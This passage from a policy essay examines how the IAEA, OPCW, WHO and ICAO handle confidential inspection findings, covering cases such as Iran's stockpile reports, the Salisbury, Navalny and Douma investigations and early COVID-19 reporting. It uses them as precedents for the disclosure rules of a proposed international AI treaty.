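By then the press had already told the public a good deal. According to The Algemeiner's *First IAEA Report on Iran's Nuclear Program Since February Shows Little Change*, Reuters saw the June report on the day the agency issued it. In February, the Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026) had quoted a confidential report within hours. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) and Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) show that the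 same thing happened on 13 November. The Board's later decision still matters because it gives readers a full text to check instead of a few quoted passages. But some of the openness that MIRI credits to the agency comes from diplomats who leak.

### Whether Iran must agree

Iran has argued that these releases are unlawful. Its safeguards agreement, which came into force in 1974, repeats the standard secrecy clause as Article 5 (IAEA). In the 2021 letter circulated by the IAEA, Iran's ambassador, Kazem Gharib Abadi, argued that under this clause publication requires Iran's agreement as well as a vote of the Board, and that the agency may publish only a summary. He objected that the agency's reports give quantities down to the gram and describe how Iran builds and operates its plants. He proposed that the agency release reports on Iran only with Iran's prior consent.

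The letter also specifies what Iran would accept. A supplementary arrangement to its agreement allows the agency to publish a list of facilities and the amounts and types of nuclear material in "effective kilograms". The effective kilogram is a weighted unit. For uranium enriched to 1% or more, the standard agreement multiplies the weight by the square of the enrichment. Most of Iran's stock was in the form of uranium hexafluoride, the compound that centrifuges use, and taking the top of each enrichment range in the June 2026 report gives this result:

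| Enrichment | Weight (kg) | Calculation | Effective kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 60% | 440.9 | 440.9 × 0.60² | 158.7 |
| Up to 20% | 184.1 | 184.1 × 0.20² | 7.4 |
| Up to 5% | 6,024.4 | 6,024.4 × 0.05² | 15.1 |
| Up to 2% | 2,391.1 | 2,391.1 × 0.02² | 1.0 |
| Total | 9,040.5 | | 182.1 |

A total of 182 effective kilograms could equally describe about 73 tonnes of uranium enriched to 5%, which is ordinary reactor fuel. If the published "types" had gone no further than "enriched uranium", aggregation would have hidden the most important fact in the report, because readers could not have told a stockpile close to weapons grade from a large store of fuel.

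Iran has a strong case on the wording of paragraph 5. Its letter treats Article VII.F less fairly, replacing the words "subject to their responsibilities to the Agency" with an ellipsis. The Board's best answer is that other provisions take precedence when a state breaks the rules. Article XII.C obliges the Board to report a violation to the General Assembly, where nearly every government has a seat, and paragraph 19 of the standard agreement allows the same reports when the agency cannot verify that a state has not diverted nuclear material. On 12 June 2025 the Board made both findings about Iran. The legal basis for releasing reports has therefore been firmer since then than in 2021, when Iran wrote its letter.

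The standard agreement provides for arbitration of many disputes over its meaning. In its letter, Iran asked instead for meetings, briefings and new procedures. The Board has kept releasing the reports, so in practice an inspected state's objection does not stop publication.

### The Parchin arrangement

In 2015 a dispute arose over the terms for inspecting Parchin, a military site near Tehran where the agency suspected Iran had once tested explosives for a nuclear weapon. That summer, as Iran and six world powers completed a nuclear deal, the agency and Iran signed a confidential arrangement for examining the site.

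The Associated Press obtained and published a draft agreement between the IAEA and Iran. According to Daily Alert's *Text of Draft Agreement between IAEA and Iran*, two officials said that the draft did not differ from the final version. Iran would supply seven environmental samples, along with photographs and videos of the agreed locations, "taking into account military concerns". The version on Fox News provides for Iranian equipment that meets the agency's specifications, and for the agency's own containers and seals. The Director General would then visit publicly as a guest of the government.

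Critics in the United States, where Congress was reviewing the nuclear deal, objected that Iran would be inspecting itself and that legislators had to vote without seeing the terms. Yukiya Amano, then the Director General, replied that he had a legal duty to keep the arrangement confidential and that it met the agency's technical standards. Iran had its own reason for secrecy, since Parchin is a working military base and photographs of it could help an attacker.

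The leaked text gives each side some support. The agency's seals and specifications would have made tampering harder, but a seal on a container cannot prove that the person who filled it took the dust from the right wall. That December the agency reported that its evidence, including the samples, did not support Iran's explanation of what the suspect building was for. Because this finding went against Iran, it is less likely that the agency had agreed to a whitewash. Outsiders still had no official account of the sampling procedure to help them judge the result.

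The arrangement was not an industrial secret, and the agency could probably have published most of it after redacting details of the base. An AI agency that let a company run a test under its supervision would likewise have to decide whether to disclose who ran the test and whose equipment was used.

### Less detail after the 2015 deal

The agency's reports on Iran became less detailed after the nuclear deal took effect in January 2016. The first reports under the deal confirmed that Iran's enriched uranium was below the limit of 300 kilograms but did not give the amount. Analysts in Washington complained that they could no longer check Iran's compliance for themselves. Yukiya Amano, the agency's director general, answered that the Security Council resolutions behind the older reports had lapsed when the deal took effect, so the agency was now reporting on a different set of obligations.

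In his FDD paper, Heinonen argued for more openness while accepting that the agency must protect confidential information. He wanted the agency to work with member states so that the international community could follow how the agency met its obligations and whether its spending had a measurable effect. Iran complained in 2021 that the reports contained far too much. By then Iran had begun to exceed the deal's limits, and the reports had become more specific again. Both complaints could be justified, because a report can leave out a total that analysts need and still include construction details that help a saboteur.

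Inspectors often use "transparency" to mean what a state tells the agency. *Advancing the Law of Weapons Control* (Gualtieri, Kellman and colleagues, 1995) explains the word in this sense when describing the reforms that followed the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme. In its letter, Iran uses the word in the same way and adds that transparency "does not mean divulging confidential information". A treaty could therefore promise extensive transparency without giving the public any right to information.

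Amano's answer shows how much the level of detail depends on the agency's instructions. The Board's request of November 2025 was much more specific, but the agency could not report facts that its inspectors were unable to collect. By June 2026 it could only give its prewar estimate of the stockpile and say that it no longer knew the stockpile's size, composition or location.

### Accusations of leaking and the loss of access

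Iran's complaints about leaks go back at least to September 2005. In a letter that year, it objected that Western media always obtained the Director General's reports before the Board met, and asked the agency to consider "the potential threat of armed attacks against nuclear facilities". In the 2021 letter, Iran identified a likely source of the leaks as GovAtom, the website used to distribute the reports. By Iran's count, the site had more than 1,000 users, including diplomats who had left their posts but kept their accounts. Iran wanted the agency to limit distribution to members of the Board. It also accused former officials, including Heinonen, of breaching confidentiality.

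In June 2025 Iranian politicians and state media made a much graver accusation, claiming that the agency had passed confidential information, including the names of nuclear scientists, to Israel. They cited documents that Iran said it had taken from Israel. Outsiders cannot easily test the claim. Israel has its own spies in Iran, and many governments receive the agency's reports, so information in Israeli hands need not have come from an inspector. The press leaks show that the agency cannot keep a widely circulated report secret, but that does not prove anyone handed over the more sensitive files behind it.

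Israel began attacking Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States struck three Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed in Cairo in September on steps for resuming inspections, but by November Iran had taken none of them. When the Board passed its resolution on 20 November, Iran declared the Cairo agreement over. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, Araghchi blamed the resolution for disrupting cooperation.

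The two sides tried again early in 2026. Iran had declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the day before the war, and inspectors had never seen it. In February the agency offered to examine the plant's design at the Tehran headquarters of Iran's atomic energy organisation instead of at the site. That would have protected the location for a while, though the agency wanted a visit to follow. On 28 February, ten days after the offer, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. In the quarter before the November 2026 Board meeting, inspectors visited only Bushehr, an undamaged nuclear power plant.

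The United States, Britain, France and Germany told that meeting that Iran was "stonewalling". They pointed out that the agency had lost track of the highly enriched uranium for a year and a half, and cited Grossi's repeated statement that no technical obstacle prevented inspectors from returning (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Agency guidelines call for monthly checks of highly enriched uranium. Grossi maintains that the safeguards agreement remains in force and that Iran cannot suspend it under any circumstances.

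Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that holding Iran responsible would reverse cause and effect and blame the victim, according to the state broadcaster Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). Iran says it intends to resume full inspections when conditions permit, but talks cannot proceed while the American president threatens further attacks on its nuclear sites. It has also protested about an American offer of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme. The Associated Press reported that the protest stressed the "confidentiality" of the agency's work and the risk that someone might exploit the information the agency holds.

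In the letters of 2026, Iran mainly blames the attacks and the threat of more for the loss of access, and it also demands confidentiality. Fear of leaks was therefore probably not the only cause. But the threat of attack is also a reason for secrecy, because a government that expects to be bombed has a strong reason to hide the location of an enrichment plant. The agency still does not know exactly where the Isfahan plant is.

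The June 2026 report shows why such a government might worry about publication as well as leaks. In it, the agency described commercial satellite images of regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan and said that Iran had stored its 20% and 60% enriched uranium inside. Anyone can buy the images, but identifying what was behind the entrance takes inspectors' knowledge. Combining the two helps governments judge the danger of a weapon, and would also help an air force choose a target.

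### Could a Director General publish alone?

MIRI is right that the IAEA works under strict secrecy rules and still releases detailed findings from its inspections, several times a year in Iran's case. But the main reason Article VII.F has not prevented this is that it does not restrict the Board. Paragraph 5 is a greater obstacle. It requires the inspected state to agree to publication, a condition MIRI does not mention when it quotes only part of the paragraph. The Board has nevertheless released reports against Iran's wishes.

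The precedent is also narrow, because Iran is under suspicion and the Board has found it in breach. When a state is in good standing, the public usually learns little more than the overall conclusion. The developer in the previous section whose new method cut training costs tenfold had broken no rule. If an AI agency followed nuclear practice, the public would probably learn that the training run was legal but not about the efficiency gain.

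Grossi speaks in public without waiting for a vote on each statement. At a Security Council meeting in October 2026, he urged Iran to grant access (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). In 2025 he told the Associated Press that Iran's stockpile was enough for as many as ten bombs if it decided to build them. During the June 2025 war the agency issued public updates on damage to nuclear sites, as it has done for the Zaporizhzhia power plant in Ukraine since 2022. This power to warn is useful, and it seems to work best with satellite images, safety information that the host country wants known, and the Director General's own judgment about figures that governments already have. These public statements do not establish a right to publish an inspected state's confidential information.

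MIRI's Article XIII would give its Director-General that right, so the IAEA is a poor precedent for it. A treaty that copied the IAEA would give the decision to the Executive Council. Under the September draft, eight of the fifteen members could then approve a release over the objections of the state concerned. The IAEA's Board, which decides most questions by simple majority, has done much the same with Iran. The November draft gives the United States and China each a veto, so the Council could not override their objections.

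## The chemical weapons inspectorate (OPCW)

An AI agency would mostly inspect private companies. The international body with the closest experience of this is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, which enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1997. Many chemicals used in weapons also have ordinary uses, so its inspectors visit commercial plants as well as military sites, and at those plants they see how a company makes its products. During the treaty negotiations, Western chemical industry associations supported the convention in principle but insisted on protection for their business information, and the final text included an annex on confidentiality.

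### The Confidentiality Annex

Under the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, information is confidential if the state that it came from and concerns designates it as such, or if the Director-General thinks that disclosure could damage that state or the working of the convention. The organisation may release what it learns in only three circumstances. It can publish general information about how the convention is working, in line with decisions of its member states. It can release anything about a state with that state's express consent. It can also release classified material when the needs of the convention require it, through procedures that the members have approved.

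None of these rules mentions a company's consent, so under the treaty a government could agree to publish a secret that belongs to one of its own firms.

The details are in a long confidentiality policy from the OPCW (2017), which sorts confidential information into three levels.

| Level | Effect of disclosure | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Would be prejudicial to the convention, a state or a company | General reports on the results of inspections, routine confidential letters |
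| Protected | Could cause substantial damage | Reports on individual inspections, unpublished details of production processes |
| Highly Protected | Would cause serious damage | Samples and their analysis, process flow diagrams, lists of customers |

When deciding whether something is confidential, the Director-General must consider how much disclosure could harm a state or a commercial firm, or help a competitor. The policy weighs these risks against the needs of verification and the benefit of publishing general information so that people trust the convention. MIRI's Article XIII has no such list of factors, and its drafters could borrow this one almost unchanged.

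Under the policy, the Director-General alone can publish only three kinds of information: facts about the organisation itself, general information that does not relate to a particular state, and unclassified information about a state that has requested or accepted the release. Requests to release anything else go to the Executive Council or to the Conference, in which all member states sit.

The policy is less clear about sending confidential information to an outside body, such as the UN Security Council, against the wishes of the state concerned. One paragraph requires a vote of the OPCW's Executive Council or the Conference. Another requires the Director-General to obtain the state's written consent, but says a state may not withhold consent to avoid its obligations under the convention. If the Executive Council wanted to expose a violation, it would probably rely on that last provision,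 much as the IAEA's Board can rely on its duty to report breaches.

### Staff duties and the disputes commission

Inspectors may request only the information their task requires, and they may not record unrelated information they happen to see. Their duty of confidentiality continues after they leave, and each signs a secrecy agreement that lasts until five years after their employment ends. The OPCW notifies a state at least 30 days before giving an employee access to confidential information about activities on that state's territory.

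The Director-General can discipline an employee who leaks, and can withdraw some financial entitlements from one who has left. For a serious breach, the Director-General may also waive the person's legal immunity so that a national court can hear the case. But under the annex the organisation is not liable for breaches by its staff, so a company could not expect compensation from the OPCW if a staff member's leak revealed its process to a competitor.

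If a member state alleges a breach, the Director-General must investigate. A company has no equivalent right and would have to persuade its government to complain. The investigation produces a full report for the people and states directly involved. Any member state can request a modified version that omits the confidential details.

A Confidentiality Commission of twenty people, four from each of the OPCW's five regional groups, considers disputes between a state and the organisation over breaches of confidentiality. It tries mediation first. If that fails, it writes a report with non-binding recommendations, although two states in dispute can agree beforehand to accept its ruling. The OPCW's *Twenty Seventh Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2025) shows that the commission still meets every year. A scientist or journalist who thinks the OPCW is withholding too much cannot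 bring a case to it.

### Managed access

Secrets are safest if inspectors never learn them, so managed access lets the inspected state hide whatever has nothing to do with chemical weapons, provided that it still proves it is complying with the convention. The convention's annex on verification lists ways to do this in a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit that the draft AI treaty also includes. The state may remove papers from offices, cover equipment and log off computers. It may ask inspectors to choose a sample of buildings at random instead of entering all of them. It may also limit chemical analysis to checking whether the convention's listed chemicals or their breakdown products are present.

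The OPCW policy extends this protection to dust, because a speck on an inspector's sleeve could reveal what a plant makes. Inspectors may have to change clothes, clean their instruments or leave personal belongings outside. An instrument that cannot be cleaned well enough may have to stay at the plant. The most sensitive diagrams can also stay there, where inspectors can read them.

A state cannot use these measures to keep awkward facts out of the inspectors' preliminary findings. If the inspectors still consider a fact relevant after consulting the state, the state may not object to its inclusion.

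An AI agency could copy the limit on chemical analysis by scanning a developer's training code with a program that reported only whether a banned technique appeared. The developer would reveal very little, but the agency would miss anything it hadn't thought to look for. It is also uncertain how well managed access would work in a serious confrontation, because no state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

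### Salisbury, 2018

On 4 March 2018 a nerve agent poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter Yulia in the English city of Salisbury. A police officer, Nicholas Bailey, also fell ill. Britain said the poison was a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents the Soviet Union had developed, and blamed Russia. Britain asked the OPCW to independently check its identification of the poison.

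An OPCW team took blood from all three victims, collected samples around the city and obtained portions of the samples British officials had taken. Four designated laboratories, outside institutes that the OPCW regularly tests for competence, analysed the material. The public version of the result, the OPCW's *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2018), is less than two pages long. It says that the laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical, and that the chemical was of high purity. It does not name the chemical, but a classified report available to every member state, including Russia, gave its name and structure.

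According to the OPCW, the British delegation asked it to share the full report with all members and to publish the summary. WGLT (2018), an American public radio station, quoted the foreign secretary, Boris Johnson, as saying "unlike the Russians we have nothing to hide". *Syria and Salisbury*, a commentary from the London defence institute RUSI, called the publication an unusual gesture intended to build trust.

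Readers of the summary had to infer that the chemical was a Novichok. The OPCW had confirmed the identification Britain gave it in private, and Britain had said "Novichok" in public, so the inference was correct if Britain had told both audiences the same thing. On the day the summary came out, Alexander Lukashevich, a Russian ambassador, pointed out in *On the "Skripal case"* (2018) that it mentioned neither Novichok nor Russia, and accused Britain of distorting the summary. He was right about the wording, but the OPCW had no mandate to say who was responsible, and Russia could read the chemical's name in the full report.

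Two days later the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, told an audience in Moscow what the laboratory at Spiez in Switzerland had found, although the OPCW keeps the names of the laboratories in an investigation secret. Arms Control Law's *Novichok between opinion and fact* (2018) recounts the episode. Lavrov confirmed that the samples contained A-234, a Novichok agent. He also said they contained traces of BZ, an incapacitating drug, and its precursors, and that NATO countries had stocked BZ while Russia had not. The laboratory's spokesman said that its contract with the OPCW required confidentiality, so it could neither confirm nor deny the claim.

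The OPCW replied on 18 April. Ahmet Üzümcü, then the Director-General, opened the Executive Council meeting by saying that his staff would not respond publicly to statements by member states. By the end of the meeting he had rebutted Lavrov in detail, and the OPCW put his opening and closing remarks online as *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2018). The BZ precursor that the laboratories found had nothing to do with Salisbury. The OPCW had put it in a control sample, a specimen of known content that shows whether a laboratory is working properly.

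Lavrov's claim was persuasive because part of it was true. A laboratory had reported the precursor, and the public, which had only the summary, could not know why. Üzümcü added that, to protect the laboratories' identities, the OPCW does not show their reports even to member states. The summary could have explained the control sample in a sentence without exposing anyone, which would have made it much harder for Lavrov to make his claim.

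On 30 June two more people fell ill in nearby Amesbury, and one of them, Dawn Sturgess, died. In a short summary of that case, the OPCW (2018) said that the chemical was the same as in Salisbury but that it could not tell whether both poisonings came from one batch. It explained that the Salisbury samples had been out in the weather and that nobody knew how the Amesbury bottle had been stored. According to Chemistry World's *Public inquiry into death of Dawn Sturgess from Novichok poisoning concludes*, a British inquiry later decided that the poison was most likely from the same batch and that Russia had made it.

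Arms Control Today's *Novichok Used in Russia, OPCW Finds* (2020) reports that in November 2019 the member states agreed to add four entries for Novichok nerve agents to the treaty's public list of chemicals that states must declare and destroy. A state cannot declare a chemical that the list does not identify, so the members accepted some spread of hazardous information in order to control these chemicals.

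### Navalny, 2020

The Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny collapsed on a flight in Siberia in August 2020 and was soon moved to a Berlin hospital. Germany asked the OPCW for help, and two designated laboratories analysed his blood and urine. The OPCW's *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2020) says he had been exposed to a cholinesterase inhibitor, a chemical similar to a nerve agent. Its traces resembled two of the newly listed types of Novichok, but the chemical itself was not on the treaty's list, so inspectors testing only for listed chemicals could have missed it.

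The format looked the same as in the Salisbury case, but the other member states received no more than the public did. The OPCW's *Case of Mr Alexei Navalny* explains that Germany asked it to share only the summary. German officials feared that knowledge of the substance could fall "into the wrong hands", according to BreakingNews.ie's *Chemical watchdog confirms Navalny poisoned with Soviet era nerve agent*. Germany had a stronger reason for secrecy than Britain, since this poison was unlisted, but the secrecy also gave Russia a better complaint. In Meduza's *Germany, UK, France, and Sweden reply to Russia’s questions about Navalny’s poisoning* (2021), Russia says that the formula is "still hidden from Russian experts", and Germany replies that it has supplied enough information for Russia to investigate.

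Other evidence partly made up for the missing report. *Poisoning of Alexei Navalny* (2022), a Council of Europe inquiry by the French politician Jacques Maire, counted five separate tests that found a Novichok-type substance, three by German, French and Swedish laboratories and two by laboratories working for the OPCW. Navalny's doctors described his symptoms and treatment in *The Lancet* without identifying the poison, so other specialists could check that a nerve agent fitted the clinical signs. Maire asked one such specialist to answer a critic whose objections Russia had taken up. When Russia asked the OPCW to comment publicly on the same objections, the Director-General declined, saying his staff did not comment on the work of outside scientists.

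Germany could also lift the confidentiality of its own documents later. In August 2021 the OPCW declassified and published Germany's original request for help because Germany asked it to (OPCW 2021). The OPCW published its correspondence with Russia about the case at Russia's request.

### The Douma leaks

The disagreement over Douma, a town near Damascus, came from inside the OPCW, whereas in both poisonings it was between governments. An attack there on 7 April 2018 killed dozens of people, and the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian government sites a week later. An OPCW fact-finding mission had to establish whether anyone had used a chemical weapon, but not who. The OPCW (2018) issued an interim report that July. The final report of March 2019 concluded that the weapon was probably chlorine gas. Stewart, in *90th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*, welcomed it for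 Britain as "extremely thorough and well-evidenced". The OPCW published more than a hundred pages of findings rather than a short summary.

In May 2019 a group of British academics published a leaked engineering assessment by Ian Henderson, an OPCW inspector who had worked in Douma. He thought the two gas cylinders at the scene had more likely been placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft. Only the Syrian government and its allies had aircraft there, so his view implied that the government's opponents had staged the attack. That November WikiLeaks published an email in which another inspector protested that a draft of the interim report misrepresented the facts. The inspector wrote that the draft overstated the evidence for chlorine, because most of the chlorinated compounds were present only in traces, and that it left out doubts about whether the victims' symptoms matched the gas.

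Fernando Arias, who had succeeded Üzümcü, told member states that Henderson's assessment concerned who was responsible, which the mission had no mandate to decide. It had therefore gone to a new OPCW team whose job was to identify attackers. In February 2020 the organisation published the results of an inquiry into the leaks. The inquiry, which called the two men Inspector A and Inspector B, found that both had deliberately breached their duty of confidentiality. Inspector A had not been a member of the mission and had written his assessment without access to all of its evidence. Inspector B had left in August 2018, before the mission did most of the work for its final report. Arias said that they were not whistleblowers but people who could not accept that the evidence did not support their views.

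The inspectors' supporters, who included the OPCW's first Director-General, José Bustani, answered that this inquiry had examined conduct and had not settled the scientific questions. They wanted the organisation to let the dissenters present their case to its other scientists. The objection is fair, because an inspector who breaks a secrecy agreement can still be right about the scientific evidence. The OPCW could reply that the mission had consulted independent engineering experts from three countries, who supported its conclusions. But it did not name those experts, so outsiders could not easily compare their work with Henderson's.

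The team responsible for identifying attackers gave a fuller answer in its own report in January 2023. It found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped both cylinders and that the gas had killed 43 people. It also investigated the theory that someone had staged the scene and found no concrete evidence for it. The official account is now much better supported than the dissenting one, but the report came nearly four years after the first leak.

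Secrecy made the dispute worse for both sides. The Confidentiality Annex has no exception for an employee who believes a report is wrong, so the inspectors could not make their doubts public without breaking the rules. The organisation was defending a conclusion while much of the material behind it remained confidential, and its critics could choose which documents to leak. If the final report had included a page on the internal disagreement and the reasons for rejecting the minority view, the leaked papers would have revealed far less.

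### Two versions of one report

The Salisbury arrangement worked as well as it did because Russia, a hostile government, had the full report. If the public summary had misstated the chemistry, Russia could have used the report to prove it and had every reason to do so. Instead, its foreign minister confirmed the A-234 and argued about BZ. That check was missing in the Navalny case, and the public had to rely on Germany and its partners as well as the OPCW. An AI agency that published only a summary would be more credible if it gave the full version to at least one government that would like to prove it wrong.

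This would hurt an AI company, because its competitors' governments would see the report. The Salisbury report contained no industrial secrets, so Britain lost little by showing it to 191 other states. The OPCW's treatment of the laboratories suggests a compromise, with a third layer of material that even member states do not see. An AI agency could give governments the test scores and the comparison between models but keep the training method in its own files. Governments could then check most of the finding but would have to trust the inspectors on the part that depended on the training method.

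The Salisbury and Navalny summaries are also weaker precedents for company inspections than they appear, because in both cases the state that requested the investigation wanted the result known. When OPCW inspectors visit a chemical plant, the policy classifies their report as Protected, and the public normally gets only general information about the inspection programme. Under these rules, an agency that tested the virus-writing model from the opening example could publish its finding only if the company's home government agreed or the member states voted for release.

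## The World Health Organization and the civil aviation agency

Nuclear and chemical inspectors usually need a vote or the inspected state's consent before they publish, while the draft AI treaty leaves the decision to one official's judgment. Two other UN agencies have rules that fall between these arrangements. The World Health Organization (WHO) may pass on a government's confidential outbreak report if any of several listed conditions is met. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets safety standards for air travel, audits every government's safety oversight and normally publishes at least part of the result.

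### Article 11 of the International Health Regulations

The International Health Regulations oblige a government to notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event that may be a "public health emergency of international concern". Such an emergency is an extraordinary event that endangers other states through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated response. Governments have a reason to delay, because other countries may respond by banning travel and trade. To reassure them, Article 11 limits what the WHO may do with their reports.

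WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) contains the current text of the regulations. The confidentiality rule covers formal notifications, consultations about less certain events, and reports of a danger that a state has found outside its own territory, for example through an infected traveller arriving from abroad. The WHO may use this information to verify and assess the event and to offer help, but it may not make the information generally available to other governments unless the states concerned agree or at least one condition in the table is met. The right-hand column gives a possible equivalent for AI.

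| Condition in Article 11 | Possible AI equivalent |
|---|---|
| The Director-General has determined that the event is an international emergency | The head of the agency has formally declared an emergency |
| The WHO has confirmed that the disease has spread between countries | A copy of a dangerous model has turned up abroad |
| Control measures are unlikely to succeed because of the nature of the disease, or the state cannot carry them out | Nobody can repair the model's safeguards, or its home government cannot make the developer withdraw it |
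| The movement of people or goods calls for immediate international controls | Other governments must act at once, for instance to block stolen copies |

A government cannot block the first condition by denying that there is an emergency. If it and the Director-General still disagree after 48 hours, a committee of experts advises the Director-General, who then decides. The WHO must also consult the government before sharing anything under Article 11. It does not need the government's consent, but the article sets no deadline for the consultation.

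If a condition is met, the WHO can share the report with other governments. It may also inform the public, but only if news of the event is already out and people need an authoritative account from an independent source. It can therefore confirm or correct a rumour, but it cannot be the first to tell the public what a confidential report contains. When an emergency is declared, Article 49 requires the Director-General to publish the declaration and the accompanying health advice, but not the government's own report.

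The WHO has more freedom with information from other sources, such as newspapers and doctors. It must ask the government concerned to verify the information, and the government has 24 hours to give a first reply. Article 11 does not list these replies among the reports the WHO holds back. The WHO has to send them in confidence to all governments that need them to respond to a risk. If the government concerned refuses an offer of help and the danger is large enough, the WHO should tell other governments what it knows.

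These rules protect informants poorly. Under Article 9, the WHO must make unofficial reports available to member states, and it may keep the source confidential only "where it is duly justified". An AI agency that copied this wording would have to justify anonymity each time an employee came forward, whereas MIRI's draft requires a justification for naming the informant.

### What the 2024 amendments changed

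Member states amended the regulations in June 2024, and the changes took effect for most of them in September 2025. Article 11 barely changed. Its first condition now also mentions a "pandemic emergency", but the regulations define this as a kind of international emergency, so the addition permits no new disclosures. Nearby articles became slightly firmer. For example, when a government refuses help, the WHO "should" now share its information with others, whereas the earlier wording was "may".

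Some governments had wanted to go much further, by making sharing the default and replacing the duty to consult the affected state with a duty to inform it. An expert committee that reviewed the proposals for the WHO in early 2023 found them generally consistent with the aim of Article 11. It was more worried by related proposals for other articles. It warned that ignoring the affected government's views might save time but damage long-term trust, and that making informal consultations compulsory might mean that the WHO heard about fewer events. The final text contains neither the new default nor the weaker duty to inform.

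### The new coronavirus in January 2020

On 31 December 2019 the health commission of Wuhan, China, announced a cluster of pneumonia cases on its website, where the WHO's China office found the notice. The next day, the WHO asked the Chinese government to verify the report. On 3 January China reported 44 patients with pneumonia of unknown cause. The WHO mentioned the cluster on social media on 4 January, and on 5 January it alerted governments through its secure website and published a notice for the public. In the public notice, the WHO gave the number of patients, said that 11 were severely ill, and reported the Chinese investigators' view that there was no evidence of significant transmission between people.

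The WHO was more cautious in private and in its technical advice. From 10 January it advised health workers to take the precautions used against diseases that spread through droplets. The Associated Press later obtained recordings of internal meetings from that month, in which WHO officials complained that China was giving them too little data to judge how the virus spread, even as the WHO publicly praised China's openness. Chinese government laboratories had decoded the virus's genome more than a week before the authorities released it.

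On 13 January Thailand confirmed the first case outside China. The next day a WHO scientist told reporters that limited transmission between people was possible, while the organisation repeated on Twitter that Chinese investigators had found "no clear evidence" of it. China confirmed such transmission on 20 January. The WHO's emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January and could not agree on whether to declare an emergency. The Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared one on 30 January.

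Member states then asked for an independent review. The panel, led by Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, a former president of Liberia, published *COVID-19: Make it the Last Pandemic* in 2021. It thought that the outbreak had probably met the criteria for an emergency by 22 January 2020, and that the WHO could have told countries to assume the virus spread between people until there was evidence that it did not. It also thought that the regulations held the WHO back more than they helped it. The panel recommended giving the WHO explicit authority to publish information on possible pandemics immediately, without a government's approval, and a right to investigate on site at short notice. It also criticised the many governments that waited through February to see what would happen, even though the WHO had declared an emergency on 30 January.

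The WHO was probably held back less by Article 11 than by poor information and the lack of any right to go and collect its own. Wuhan had announced the cluster, so the WHO could discuss it publicly from the start, and the Thai case met the condition about international spread within two weeks. But WHO staff did not visit Wuhan until 20 January. A body that depends on a government for data also has a reason not to contradict that government, which may explain some of the praise. An AI agency that could test models itself would be in a much stronger position, provided its public statements separated its own findings from what a developer had told it. In January 2020 the WHO attributed the reassuring claim to Chinese investigators, but many readers would have taken it as the WHO's own conclusion.

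### How ICAO's audits became public

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits whether governments can supervise their own airlines and airports, but it cannot ground an airline. Its auditors examine eight elements, including aviation law, trained staff, licensing and surveillance. In the 1990s these reviews were voluntary and strictly confidential, according to *Implications of Transparency in the International Civil Aviation Organization's Universal Safety Oversight* (Blumenkron, 2009), a law thesis that traces how this changed.

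| From | Other governments could see | The public could see |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Summaries of mandatory audits | Only what a state chose to release |
| 2004–05 | Full audit reports | The same |
| 2006 | Full reports and significant safety concerns | Extracts, if the audited state agreed |
| 2008 | The same | At least a one-page chart, with every audited state's consent |
| 2014 | The same | The chart and any unresolved significant safety concern |

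The ICAO Assembly, in which all member states sit, approved mandatory audits in 1998. Warwick, reporting for the aviation press, described them as the organisation's first "enforcement" powers, covering all 185 members. *Evolution from voluntary assessment to mandatory audits* explains that each state had to sign the same memorandum with no changes. The Assembly also called for greater openness about the results, although members had been divided. Blumenkron counts 41 states that wanted to release audit information and 53, all African, that regarded the findings as confidential.

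By the middle of 2004, follow-up visits had shown that 36 states were making little progress in fixing problems. According to *Leading a Quest for Transparency* (Rosenkrans, 2007), a proposal to name them publicly failed in ICAO's Air Navigation Commission that November. The Assembly instead gave every government access to the full reports. Assad Kotaite, the president of ICAO's governing Council, pointed to a recent run of crashes when he explained the policy to FlightGlobal.

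In 2005, the Council added a procedure for the worst cases. The Chicago Convention, ICAO's founding treaty, requires the Council to report violations to all member states. France's representative insisted that the procedure be a last resort, used only after a state had held talks with ICAO's staff and the Council and had failed to act on the Council's recommendation. The Council first considered using the procedure in 2008, in a closed session.

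At a conference in March 2006, aviation regulators agreed to publish the results. FlightGlobal reported that some governments, mainly in the developing world, had wanted to keep them from the public because they feared for their airlines and tourism. Kotaite won these governments over with a two-year delay, during which they could bring their oversight up to standard. The conference also agreed that ICAO would name any state that still refused publication.

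By the end of 2006, 87 of 189 member states (46%) had consented. On 28 March 2008, days after the deadline, ICAO named six that had not: Iran, Kazakhstan, Kiribati, Sierra Leone, Swaziland and Zimbabwe. Less than four months later, it announced that every audited state had consented. The threat of being named evidently worked, at least in getting consent.

Most governments agreed to disclose very little. They could choose between a chart and a report, and AeroSafety World (2008) found that of the 76 states whose choice was known that summer, 61 had picked the chart alone, including Britain, France, Australia and Sweden. The chart scores each of the eight elements from 1 to 10 and shows the world average beside it. Indonesia released its report as well. The 272-page document shows that Indonesia fell short on 45% of what the auditors examined, against a world average of 40%, and identifies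 the problems. The published reports are shorter versions of the ones governments receive.

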